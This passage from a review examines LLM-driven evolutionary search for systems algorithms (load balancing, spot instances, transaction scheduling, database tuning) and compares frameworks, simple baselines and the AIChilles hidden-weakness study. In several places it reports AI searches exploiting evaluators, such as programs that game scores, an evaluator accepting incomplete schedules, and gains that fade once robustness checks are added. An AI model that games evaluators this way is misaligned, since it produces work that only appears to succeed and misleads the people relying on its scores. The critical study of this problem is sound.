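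An expert's place now depends only on its rank, so the computer can calculate all the places at once with fast array operations. But the rule ignores how much the loads differ, so one extremely busy expert would still overload its GPU without the earlier copying step. In the group's simulator, the zigzag balanced the load as well as DeepSeek's program did, with the average GPU load at 0.66 of the highest in both cases.

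The evolved program takes 1.51 milliseconds. The group also had access to an unpublished program from a leading AI company, which takes 19.5 milliseconds. The reported 13-fold speed-up is relative to that program. According to the October study, the company's engineers had already used the zigzag. Their code was private, so the models had probably not seen it, and the search seems to have found the idea independently. Since both programs use the zigzag, the speed-up must come from a better implementation, including the use of the pattern at more stages.

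This run was also not typical. The case study credits the 1.51-millisecond program to ShinkaEvolve, whose mean score on the task was below the human score with both models. The program saves 18 milliseconds each time the system rebalances, so its value depends on how often that happens.

### Spot instances

The spot-instance result is more a change in strategy. At each moment, the program decides whether to use a spot machine, pay for a normal one, or wait. Under Uniform Progress, the published policy, a job that needs 10 hours of computing and has 20 hours to finish should complete half an hour of computing every hour. If it falls behind, it must run on a spot machine if one is available and on a normal one otherwise.

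Steady progress sounds prudent, but it ignores the time needed to set up each new machine. Let $d$ be this delay, $L$ the time for which a spot machine stays available, and $p$ its price as a fraction of the normal price. If the customer also pays during set-up, the job pays for $L$ hours and gets $L - d$ hours of work. Each useful hour therefore costs

$$\frac{pL}{L - d}$$

times the normal price. The spot machine saves money only if $L > d/(1-p)$. With a 12-minute delay and a 70% discount, it has to last for more than about 17 minutes. A machine that disappears after 15 minutes provides three minutes of work, at one and a half times the normal price per useful minute.

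Uniform Progress takes spot machines even when they come and go quickly. The job then keeps repeating its set-up, makes little progress and falls further behind, until it has to pay for normal machines. Cheng and colleagues call this the changeover trap.

OpenEvolve's policy from the October study avoids the trap by waiting selectively. It records how long spot machines have recently lasted and calculates the slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the time the job still needs. If there is plenty of slack and spot machines look unstable, it skips an available one and waits for a better one. Waiting costs no money but uses up slack, so when slack runs low, the policy moves the job to a normal machine and keeps it there until it has rebuilt a safety margin.

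GEPA's policy from the December study bases its thresholds on how long spot machines stayed available in past periods. After locking the job onto a normal machine, it returns to spot machines only if they have been available for at least the median length of those periods and there is enough slack. It also waits longer when availability is high and rising. Both policies met every deadline in the simulator.

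GEPA's policy cut costs by 6% on average compared with Uniform Progress. The 35% that the group often quotes is the saving on the most favourable recorded workload, so a customer with a mixture of jobs should expect a saving closer to 6%. The choice of framework also mattered a great deal. With either model, policies from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve cost 3 to 11% more on average than Uniform Progress.

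### Faster code and new algorithms

Other results are mainly better engineering. In the table-reordering task, the language model can skip some work if a row's text begins the same way as the previous row's. For example, sorting a table of film reviews by film and putting the title first lets the model process each title once rather than once per review.

The published algorithm looks for such groupings by repeatedly counting the values in the table. OpenEvolve's program counts them once and stores the result, replaces slow library calls with direct array operations, and stops splitting the table into ever smaller groups to avoid early repetition. These changes account for the threefold speed-up, which is useful, but they don't reduce the larger expense of running the language model. That expense depends on how much text the model can reuse, which is about the same as before.

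Transaction scheduling is a better test of novelty. A transaction is a group of database operations that must take effect together. Transactions that need the same record can delay each other, so their order affects the makespan, the total time to finish all the transactions. Cheng, Kabcenell and colleagues (2024) introduced a policy called Shortest Makespan First in *Towards Optimal Transaction Scheduling*. The policy repeatedly takes a small random sample of the waiting transactions and schedules the one from that sample that would add least to the makespan. In a modified version of the RocksDB storage engine, their system processed up to 3.9 times as many transactions.

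OpenEvolve started from a random scheduler and arrived at the same policy. This was the online version of the problem, in which the scheduler must work fast, cannot revise its decisions and does not know in advance exactly which records each transaction will use. The policy and its code had been public since 2024, and Cheng and colleagues think the models had probably seen the paper in training. The result is therefore weak evidence that a search can invent such a policy.

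In the offline version, the scheduler sees the whole batch in advance and can rearrange it. The group knew of no published solution, so the models could not have recalled one. The program in the October study sorts the transactions by number of writes and then by length, and tries each one in every position. It then makes a fixed number of attempts to improve the order by swapping two transactions, and finally tries a few random orders. The December study's program also calculates, for each pair of transactions, how much time it would save to run one before the other, and adds up the savings like votes. It uses the totals to produce one of several starting orders, then improves each order with small changes.

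These programs combine standard techniques in ways that appear to be new. Their quality is harder to judge because the baseline is still Shortest Makespan First, which must choose an order much faster and with less information. For a batch of 500 transactions, that policy examines at most 4,000 choices if it samples eight at a time, while one pass of the October program tries 250,000 complete orders. An expert's solution after a week of work on the offline problem would have been a fairer baseline.

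The size of the gain is also unclear, since the December study gives both 34% and 60%. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the score as $10^6/(1 + \text{makespan})$. By this formula, the best mean in the table corresponds to a makespan about 36% shorter than the baseline's, so the 60% that the December study describes as a cut in the makespan is probably a rise in the score. *Evolution or Illusion?* also found that the evaluator accepts schedules that leave out some transactions, although the programs printed in the two Berkeley studies schedule all of them.

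### What the headline figures leave out

Several other figures are inconsistent. For spot instances in several regions, the December summary table gives a saving of 26%, while the text gives 17%. The October study gives 26% in one place and 48% in another, and *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, by Li, Xia and colleagues, also gives 48%. The best mean in the December table of scores is 14% below the baseline. For a single region, the summary table gives an average saving of 7% and a maximum of 16%, while the text gives 6% and 35%. The load-balancing speed-up is fivefold in one list and 13-fold elsewhere.

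Most of the conflicting figures match the October results, so the group probably carried them over when it expanded the paper. The discrepancies don't undermine the main finding, but the means over three runs are a better guide than any of the headline percentages.

The reported times and costs also leave out the hours or days that people spend on set-up, which the group did not measure consistently. Set-up choices affect the results. In one spot-instance experiment, the evolved policies cut costs by 7.7% when the evaluator returned an overall cost, 13.0% when it returned details of the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when it returned a full breakdown for every recorded workload. Somebody has to find out which kind of feedback works best, and each attempt needs another run.

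The price of the search matters less and less. *LEVI* (2026) used smaller models to run several of the same tasks on a budget of $4.50 each, far less than the cost of a few hours of a researcher's time.

### How much faster research could become

Cheng and colleagues argue that a search finds a solution in orders of magnitude less time than a person needs. Even if this is right, the effect on a whole project is much smaller. In the group's survey of 31 PhD students, algorithm design and evaluation together took up 41.6% of research time. If a framework reduced both to nothing and left the rest unchanged, the project would take 58.4% of its former time. The speed-up would be

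$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.416} = \frac{1}{0.584} \approx 1.7.$$

This is an upper limit. If the framework removed 90% of the work in those two stages, the speed-up would be 1.6. If the researchers then spent an extra tenth of the original project time on a more robust evaluator, it would fall to 1.4. The group states that ADRS makes the other stages neither easier nor harder, but it also advises adding varied workloads, several measures of quality and tests designed to catch cheating. An unattended search through hundreds of candidates needs all of these, whereas a person trying five algorithms by hand can often do without some of them.

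The calculation has limits too, because it relies on a small survey at one university and measures the time for one project, whereas a researcher could supervise several searches at once. It also ignores quality. People tend to stop after a breakthrough, while a search can keep finding small improvements, which may add up to a better algorithm than anyone would have had the patience to write. Cheng and colleagues expect researchers to use the time they save to choose and define problems, much as a professor guides students. They also expect the field to attract more people, because not everyone would need to be an expert at solving the problems.

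### Evolving the evaluator for databases

To go beyond 1.7, AI has to take over other stages as well. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) try using AI to build the evaluator. Databases need this because testing a change can be slow. For one change to the memory management of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, it takes three minutes to recompile the software, 30 to load the data and another 30 to run the queries. At that rate, testing 300 candidates one after another would take 13 days.

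Their method has two loops. The inner loop evolves a policy as before. The outer loop changes the evaluator, runs the inner loop with it, tests the resulting policies on the real database and uses any discrepancies to improve the evaluator again. For the three problems the researchers tried, the code for the loops came to about 5,000, 1,200 and 7,000 lines, so automating the evaluator still takes a good deal of set-up.

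One problem was deciding which pages of data to remove from memory when it is full. The first simulator closely copied PostgreSQL's internal structure but left out the progress of running queries, so no policy could take into account which pages a query would need next. Looser versions allowed unrealistic policies, such as ones that searched all of memory before each removal. The simulator improved once the outer loop was given the code and real performance of three existing policies. It also began to account for the disk write needed before removing a modified page. In PostgreSQL, the best evolved policy found the required page in memory up to 19.8% more often than the best baseline and reduced disk traffic by 11.4%.

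Another problem was choosing indexes, which are data structures that speed up searches but take up storage. Researchers usually judge them by the database's own cost estimates, which turned out to be misleading. One existing method reduced the estimated cost by 49.7% and another by 42.6%, yet queries ran about 8% slower with the first. The outer loop switched to measured running times and controlled noise by warming up and timing each query separately. The evolved policy then made queries 6.3% faster than the best baseline on the benchmark used in the search, and 5.8% faster on a different one. These figures exclude eight long-running queries that indexes hardly help, so the gain over the full benchmarks would be smaller.

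The largest gains came from rewriting queries into equivalent but faster forms. The outer loop chose which queries and rewriting rules to test, and used the measurements to rule out poor combinations. On two benchmarks, the average query ran 5.4 and 6.8 times as fast as in unmodified PostgreSQL. The rewritten queries ran 2.6 and 4.0 times as fast as those produced by R-Bot, an existing system that asks a language model how to rewrite each query. R-Bot takes over a minute to rewrite a query, while the evolved policy is ordinary code and takes less than a millisecond.

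A few very slow queries account for much of the average gain. One fell from over 300 seconds to 7.3, while the median query time fell by only 13% on one benchmark and 35% on the other. The researchers also evolved a separate policy for each benchmark, and the held-out test queries differed from those used in the search only in their specific values. The results are therefore good evidence that the method would help a company that runs the same kinds of query every day, but weaker evidence that it would help one whose queries keep changing.

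## The case that people's choices matter more than the search method

Several of the Berkeley gains depended on something a person supplied, such as a hint, a varied set of starting programs or the right kind of feedback. Some researchers think this pattern is general, and that most of the improvement comes from the model, the problem statement and the search space, while evolutionary features such as islands, archives and selection rules add little. If so, a much simpler search that uses the same model on the same problem should do about as well.

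### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two methods. *Independent random sampling* gives a model the same prompt many times, scores every program and keeps the best. *Sequential conditioned sampling* works in generations of 20 programs. The first generation comes from the plain prompt. For each later program, the prompt also includes three programs, with their scores, picked at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. High-scoring programs are no more likely to be picked than others. After ten generations the method starts again from scratch, and at the end it returns the best program.

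The researchers compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received the same prompt, which contained very little expert knowledge. The budget paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve, while its published circle-packing run used 150.

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, including the same two ties. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

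The baselines were also competitive in other fields, including the design of agent scaffolds. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. First drafts almost never ran in those competitions, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired its own code. This suggests that feedback from errors, at least, is worth using.

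Risi works at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped with the runs, so the work does not come from a hostile competitor.

### The prompt and the problem statement

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known sum of radii, suggests where to put large and small circles, and names a numerical optimiser that the program could call. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in three runs out of three. With a minimal prompt and everything else unchanged, it succeeded in one run out of three. The sample is tiny, and if the prompts made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way between the prompts one time in five. But a comparison between frameworks clearly means little if each one uses its own prompt.

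Hints that help one method can hurt another. The same expert prompt lowered independent sampling's total from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

Their best example concerns the problem statement. The uncertainty inequality involves a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For symmetric functions where neither $f(0)$ nor $\hat f(0)$ is positive, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ is always at least some constant $C$, and the problem is to find the largest such $C$. The product for any valid function is an upper limit on $C$, so the search is for a function with a small product.

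The usual approach takes functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x),$$

where each $H_{4n}$ is a standard polynomial and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. Mathematicians had used $N = 3$ and reached a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept $N = 3$ and lowered the limit to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. By these rounded figures, the new formulation gained about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

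This is one problem with at most eight numbers to choose, so almost any competent search could find good values. The methods' results differ more on harder problems. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both baselines reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The methods had clearly not all reached the same limit, although AlphaEvolve's larger budget or extra guidance could explain its lead.

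The study also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost over $70 each time. The circle-packing results show how misleading a single run can be. A budget of $20 may also be too small for a complex framework to make up for its overheads. Gideoni and colleagues expect the same result at larger budgets, and cite a study of mathematical proof search in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

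### Comparisons at equal cost

A much larger test from IBM Research deals with both weaknesses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares independent sampling with OpenEvolve and two newer frameworks, AdaEvolve and EvoX. The researchers ran each framework 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, and used GPT-5 mini throughout.

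Most earlier comparisons gave each method the same number of candidates. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs as well as the task description, so each candidate uses more tokens. In Oved and colleagues' runs, one evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, so they gave both methods the same number of tokens. They also removed programs that had exploited the evaluator.

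| Task | Independent samples for the price of one evolved candidate | Evolution's lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1 to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 2 to 4% |
| Prism | 4.8 | under 1% |

The ranges cover the three frameworks, but the size of evolution's lead depended far more on the task than on the framework. Evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 task-framework pairings and was very slightly behind on one. The other three pairings all involve the Heilbronn problem, in which the program places points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Small edits keep improving a good arrangement of points, whereas a fresh attempt loses that progress.

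These figures are less damaging to evolution than they look. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving when the comparison ended, while evolution was still gaining, so a larger budget would probably widen the gap. A small percentage lead can also matter a lot. If an evolved circle packing scores 2.636, a 4% lead puts the best independent sample at about 2.53. People had already reached 2.634, so here 4% separates a record from an unremarkable answer. However, Gideoni and colleagues got 2.632 from independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model, perhaps helped by a different prompt, made up most of the gap without evolution.

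Some selection may be worth having even if archives and islands are not. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that stores only the best program so far. In each round the model proposes 64 or 512 separate edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as well. With an open model of 20 billion parameters, the method set a published record for circle packing in under five hours. The margin over the previous record was less than a hundred-millionth, so the result is interesting for the method's simplicity. With equal numbers of model calls, Hill Sampling beat repeated sampling on circle packing and did at least as well on two other problems.

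GEPA's developers expect this kind of greedy selection to get stuck. Perhaps it avoids getting stuck here because hundreds of different edits per round provide the variety that other frameworks get from an archive. Beck and colleagues recommend trying it before adding anything more complicated.

Evolution has clearer support in a study of mobile networks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a network's capacity between groups of users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving to the end. The comparison is by proposals rather than tokens, so it may favour evolution, but a method that has stopped improving would not benefit much from a larger budget.

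### The reply from newer frameworks

The developers of newer frameworks agree that the older ones waste effort. They blame fixed search rules, and have built systems that change how they search as they run.

AdaEvolve tracks how fast each island is improving. Let $G$ be a running average of the squared fractional improvements on an island. Leaving out a tiny constant, the chance that the next round explores instead of refining a good program is

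$$I = 0.1 + \frac{0.6}{1 + \sqrt{G}}.$$

A stalled island therefore explores 70% of the time, and a productive one explores less. AdaEvolve also gives more rounds to islands whose recent gains are large relative to the best score on any island, and starts a new island when all existing ones stall. If progress still does not resume, it makes a separate call to a language model, which analyses the problem, the evaluator and the failed attempts, then suggests a new approach for later prompts.

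With GPT-5 and 50 model calls per problem, AdaEvolve averaged 61.3 out of 100 on 172 programming problems, compared with 50.8 for OpenEvolve. When AdaEvolve's developers switched off one part at a time, removing the system's suggested approaches did the most harm, cutting the circle-packing average from 2.629 to 2.521. In one run, a suggestion to use a numerical optimiser raised the total from 2.541 to 2.610 in the next round. OpenEvolve's developer had supplied much the same hint by hand. The most valuable part of AdaEvolve therefore automates a choice that people used to make. This partly supports the sceptics, because the choice matters, but it also suggests that a person doesn't always have to make it.

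The evidence for the exploration formula is weaker. Even an island that improved by 10% in every round would have $\sqrt{G} = 0.1$ and still explore about 65% of the time, so the formula hardly changes the exploration rate in practice. When the developers replaced it with a fixed rate of 30%, the circle-packing average fell to 2.591, but this may show only that 30% is too low.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) evolves the search strategy as well as the programs. It starts by picking earlier programs at random. In a 100-round run, it checks progress every ten rounds. If the best score has barely risen, GPT-5 writes new code for choosing the parent program, the other examples in the prompt, and the kind of change to request. GPT-5 bases this code on how previous strategies performed and a summary of the current programs. On a signal-processing task, EvoX moved from random choice to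 refining the best program, then combining programs with different strengths, then larger redesigns, and finally small adjustments. Its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that used the random strategy throughout.

On six Berkeley systems tasks, each run with two models, EvoX had a higher mean than OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve in 11 of 12 comparisons. The appendix also gives results for the random strategy, which does not select by score. The random strategy matched or beat the best of those three frameworks in seven of the 12 comparisons. It also beat EvoX on Cloudcast with GPT-5 and on table reordering with Gemini, but EvoX beat it in the other ten and in all 16 comparisons on mathematical and signal-processing tasks. Adapting the strategy therefore seems to improve results, while much of the fixed search procedure in earlier frameworks may not.

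*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, which replaces single model calls with a series of coding agents. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes code, runs experiments and studies the logs. It then stores its files in an archive and adds its findings to a short research digest. The next agent can read the digest but starts with an empty context, which avoids the decline in quality that comes with a very long session.

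This arrangement lets agents keep working on an idea that makes the score worse at first. On Cloudcast, one agent had a solution costing $772. The next treated the task as a formal optimisation problem, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another attempt also failed. A later agent read the notes, simplified the formulation and cut the cost to $644. A framework that chooses parents by score would probably have dropped the idea after the first failure.

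Over ten runs with OpenAI's o3 model, Engram's average best cost on Cloudcast was $662, and its best run, at $625, beat the human result of $626. Karimi and colleagues report that Engram beat the human result on eight of nine problems, and that it beat OpenEvolve on seven and matched it on two. In one of their tests, which started from the published table-reordering algorithm, a more detailed prompt helped about as much as switching from OpenEvolve to Engram. The prompt raised OpenEvolve's average score from 0.689 to 0.712, and switching to Engram with the same prompt raised it to 0.732.

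None of the three developers compares a framework with independent sampling at equal cost. The AdaEvolve paper compares 50 model calls with one. EvoX and its random strategy run for the same number of rounds, but their model calls may differ in price. Karimi and colleagues sampled 100 single-shot programs from each of several models on Cloudcast without matching the spending, and all the programs were worse than the human solution. The omission matters most for AdaEvolve, which used about 1.5 times as many tokens per candidate as OpenEvolve in Oved and colleagues' runs. Oved and colleagues' equal-token test is still the best evidence on AdaEvolve and EvoX, and it finds a large advantage on only one of five tasks.

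### Plain coding agents

The few direct tests suggest that a coding agent benefits from some structure around it, though it may not need an evolutionary framework. On Cloudcast, a single agent with the same tools as Engram averaged a cost of $902. Summarising its earlier work to free up space lowered the cost to $765, and passing the best code to a series of fresh agents lowered it to $700. The full Engram system, with its archive and digest, reached $662. The single agent also ran fewer useful experiments, so part of the difference is that it gave up early.

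The EvoTrias experiment, in which the agent gained more inside an evolutionary loop than alone, points to the same conclusion. But in both studies, the developers of the more complex system ran the comparison and did not match the total cost.

The framework may matter less than having some way to build on earlier results. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports held-out scores of 0.862 for both OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve on a prediction task, and 0.852 to 0.856 for programs from partway through a ShinkaEvolve run. *AgentDiscover* (2026) instead lets the agent choose which earlier ideas and programs to look up in a database, where a traditional selection rule is one possible query.

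### What is left for researchers

If the problem statement matters more than the search, the researcher's job shifts towards choosing and stating problems. The Berkeley group expects and welcomes this. In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is less sure that the field is ready. He agrees that AI will do best where a reliable test exists, and expects testing to become the most important part of software engineering. But he worries that systems research already spends too much effort on raising scores without asking whether the scores matter. His example is TPC-C, a database benchmark that companies and academics have tuned for even though it represents real use very poorly.

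Brooker also doubts that researchers will use the time saved on algorithms to find better problems, because choosing problems is already the bottleneck. Academics are often cut off from the people who use their systems, and deciding what to build takes more experience and taste than improving a score does. Extra time does not give them that contact or judgment. He thinks the next decade could be the field's best yet, or could bring "100x more papers and 10x less insight", depending partly on what conferences and funders reward.

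Both positions treat problem selection as the valuable work, but they differ over whether it will improve by itself once optimisation takes little effort. Brooker is more convincing on this point, because a group that can produce a paper from any benchmark in a week has less reason to question the benchmark. However, his argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet measured whether these tools have changed which problems researchers choose.

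The division of labour between people and these systems may also shift again. AdaEvolve can suggest an approach that a developer once had to supply. With GPT-5.2 and a prompt that gave no strategy, Engram found a dynamic-programming method for Cloudcast that cost $622. But in both cases, people chose the problem and how to score it.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing studies usually vary one thing at a time and rarely use the same tasks. A decisive test would vary the search method, the prompt and the search space together, while keeping the model and evaluator fixed. The methods should include independent sampling, Hill Sampling, an adaptive framework such as EvoX and a plain coding agent. Each method would run with a minimal prompt and an expert prompt, on both the original search space and a wider one. Somebody who had not seen any method's mistakes would write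 the expert prompt. Every combination would get the same amount of money for model calls and evaluations. Researchers could then see whether scores change more with the method or with the prompt and search space that people supplied.

Each combination needs many runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, AdaEvolve led on the Heilbronn problem when each framework had one run, and EvoX led when each had 40. The budget also has to be large enough for the scores to level off. The sceptics' view implies that all the methods will level off at about the same score, while defenders of evolution should expect its lead to grow on problems that reward long refinement. Oved and colleagues used an average of 194 million tokens for 40 runs of 200 rounds. At that rate, testing every combination of four methods, two prompts, two search spaces and ten tasks would take about 31 billion tokens, which is expensive but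 within reach of a large laboratory.

One more condition would test whether a search can make the most important human choice itself. For the uncertainty inequality, the evaluator could accept any valid function instead of a short list of coefficients for $N = 3$. If an adaptive framework then got below 0.3521 by finding a richer family of functions, and independent sampling at the same cost did not, the framework would have done what Gideoni and colleagues did by hand.

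## The case that evolved programs hide weaknesses

Those who disagree over search methods judge success by the evaluator's score, but other critics doubt that the score measures enough. Cheng and colleagues base their case for automation on tests with predefined workloads, and such tests are reliable only for the workloads they contain.

The main evidence for the critics' view comes from *AICHILLES* (2026), by Zhou, Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University. *AICHILLES* describes a tool, AIChilles, that looks for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the program it replaced. Zhou, Li and colleagues call each such failing a hidden weakness.

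### Four ways to be worse

Software tests usually need somebody to state the right answer for each input. AIChilles avoids this by using the human-written program $P$ as the reference for the evolved program $P'$. On a workload $w$, $P$ either fails, written $\bot$, or finishes with solution quality $q$, running time $t$ and peak memory use $m$. The same letters with a prime describe $P'$. The evolved program has a hidden weakness if at least one valid workload $w$ meets one of these conditions:

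| Weakness | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correctness | $P'(w) = \bot$ and $P(w) \neq \bot$ |
| Time | $t' > F_t \cdot t$ |
| Memory | $m' > F_m \cdot m$ |
| Quality | $q' < q$ |

The user chooses the factors $F_t$ and $F_m$, so the number of time and memory weaknesses depends partly on how much extra time and memory the user will accept. A single bad workload is enough to meet a condition, even if that workload is rare in practice.

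### How the tool searches

AIChilles first works out which workloads are valid. It parses the evaluator's code and collects the constants, default values and other numbers that describe a workload. A language model then infers a sensible range for each setting and the rules that connect the settings. On the Prism task, for example, every AI model must fit on one GPU. (When a language model also had to find the settings, it returned a different list on each attempt.) The tool turns the ranges and rules into a workload generator and runs the human-written program on the generated workloads. If that program fails, the tool corrects the generator.

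Four agents then search separately for crashes, slowness, memory growth and worse answers. Zhou and colleagues split the work because a single agent that had found one crash kept producing variations of it. Each agent alters earlier workloads to widen the gap between the two programs. The tool runs both programs and applies the conditions itself, so it doesn't rely on a language model to decide what counts as a weakness.

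The agents could still find the same fault many times. To avoid this, AIChilles counts how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours workloads that produce a new pattern of counts. This works better than comparing the workloads themselves, since two very different workloads can follow the same path through the code, or recording only which lines run, since many slow programs run the same lines as before but far more often. The tool then groups the failures by the function in which the program did most of its computation, and counts each group as one weakness.

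Zhou and colleagues compared AIChilles with random testing, two other standard testing methods and a single agent, each with a six-hour limit. The other methods found some crashes but no quality weaknesses, which often depend on an unusual combination of settings. On Prism, a search with AIChilles cost about $9 in model calls.

### Forty-nine weaknesses in 30 programs

The researchers applied three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) to five of the Berkeley tasks, each with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations. AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses in these programs: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, seven in correctness and six in quality.

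AdaEvolve's programs had all four types of weakness. Engram's had fewer weaknesses, and only in correctness and time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Engram's transaction schedulers stayed closer to the human program, while AdaEvolve replaced the whole method. The transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve evolved with GPT-5 alone had five weaknesses in time and four in memory. The model also made a difference on expert load balancing, where AdaEvolve's program had three types of weakness when Claude wrote it and none when GPT-5 did.

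The counts are lower limits, because a search can miss weaknesses. For example, the tool recorded no quality weakness for Engram, but the researchers read Engram's Prism program themselves and explain how it can get stuck with a worse placement than the human program would choose.

### Model placement

In Prism, each GPU needs spare memory for its models' intermediate results. The pressure on a GPU is the demand from its models divided by the memory left over, and the aim is to keep the highest pressure low. The 45-line human-written program sorts the models by demand and puts each on the feasible GPU with the lowest current pressure.

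Engram's program has 456 lines. It tries several orders and several placement rules, and after each attempt it runs up to 25 rounds of swapping models between pairs of GPUs to improve the placement. It recalculates the pressures for every trial swap. The program scores higher on the evaluator's workloads, but its running time grows much faster as GPUs are added. A placement that takes too long to compute can be out of date by the time it is ready, because demand has changed.

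OpenEvolve's program is only 66 lines long but has similar problems. Before it puts a model on a GPU, it checks the pressure on every other GPU. With $M$ models and $G$ GPUs, its work grows in proportion to $MG^2$, compared with $MG$ for the human program. For 50 models, going from 10 GPUs to 100 increases the human program's work from about 500 steps to 5,000, and the evolved program's from about 5,000 to 500,000. The evolved program also gives large models priority. That helped on the evaluator's workloads, but size is not part of the objective, and the rule can misplace small models with heavy demand.

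### Expert load balancing

AdaEvolve's load balancer, written with Claude, has a simpler fault. The program must decide how many copies of each expert to make. The human version adds one copy at a time, always of the expert with the highest load per copy, and recalculates the loads after each one.

To save time, the evolved version adds copies in batches of 20. It calculates the loads once, lists the busiest experts and gives one copy to each. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries, but the loop still runs for 20 slots, so it reads past the end of the list and crashes.

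The same shortcut can produce worse answers without causing a crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one copy each, and there is room for three more copies. The human version gives all three to the first expert, cutting its load per copy from 90 to 22.5. Assigning the three as a batch gives each expert one more copy and leaves the first with a load of 45 per copy, twice as high.

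### Putting the search inside the loop

Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies on AdaEvolve with Claude. The first was to describe the four types of weakness in the prompt and ask the model to avoid them. The second was to run 100 rounds of AIChilles on every candidate. If the tool found a weakness, they gave the candidate a penalty of −100 and showed the model the workload that exposed the weakness.

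| Task | Human program | AdaEvolve | With warnings | With AIChilles in the loop | Weaknesses left after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 | Correctness |
| Expert load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 | Time |
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 | Time, quality |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 | Correctness |
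| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 | Time, memory |

Despite the warnings, all five programs still had at least one weakness. When AIChilles was part of the evolution loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains shrank. The gain on Prism fell from 19% to zero, the gain on transaction scheduling fell from 49% to 3.9%, and the gain on table reordering roughly halved. The load-balancing score rose from 0.141 to 0.153, perhaps because the failed workloads gave the model useful information. The rise could also be chance, since that evaluator is noisy.

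These results probably overstate both how safe the remedy makes the programs and how much it has to reduce their gains. The same tool guided the search and tested the final programs, so they may have weaknesses it cannot find. The penalty also treats a moderate slowdown on one odd workload like a crash, so a milder penalty might have kept more of the gain on Prism.

When Zhou and colleagues showed their findings to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram, the developers acknowledged that if an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit that goal more aggressively and reveal gaps in the evaluator. The transaction scheduling example supports this explanation, because its evaluator scores only the total time of the finished schedule and so did not reward the search for keeping the scheduler itself fast.

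### Are the bad workloads likely?

A valid workload in this study has to run on the human program and fall within ranges that a language model rates as realistic, but it does not have to be likely. The model is also prompted to vary settings that the original program fixes, such as the number of GPUs. The load-balancing crash requires an average of 36 copies of every expert, which few operators would choose.

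A weakness that few workloads trigger is still a risk when outsiders choose the workload. A customer of a shared database who knew which transactions slow down the scheduler could send them deliberately. In other systems, the risk depends on how often ordinary workloads trigger the weakness.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, who include two of Engram's developers, measured this on real data in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026). In their main task, requests for an AI service arrive one at a time, and the program must accept or reject each one without knowing how many will follow. Accepted requests go into a batch with limited room, and the aim is to fill it with the most valuable ones. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival. The researchers used Engram to evolve programs on two days of recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, then tested the programs on five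 later days.

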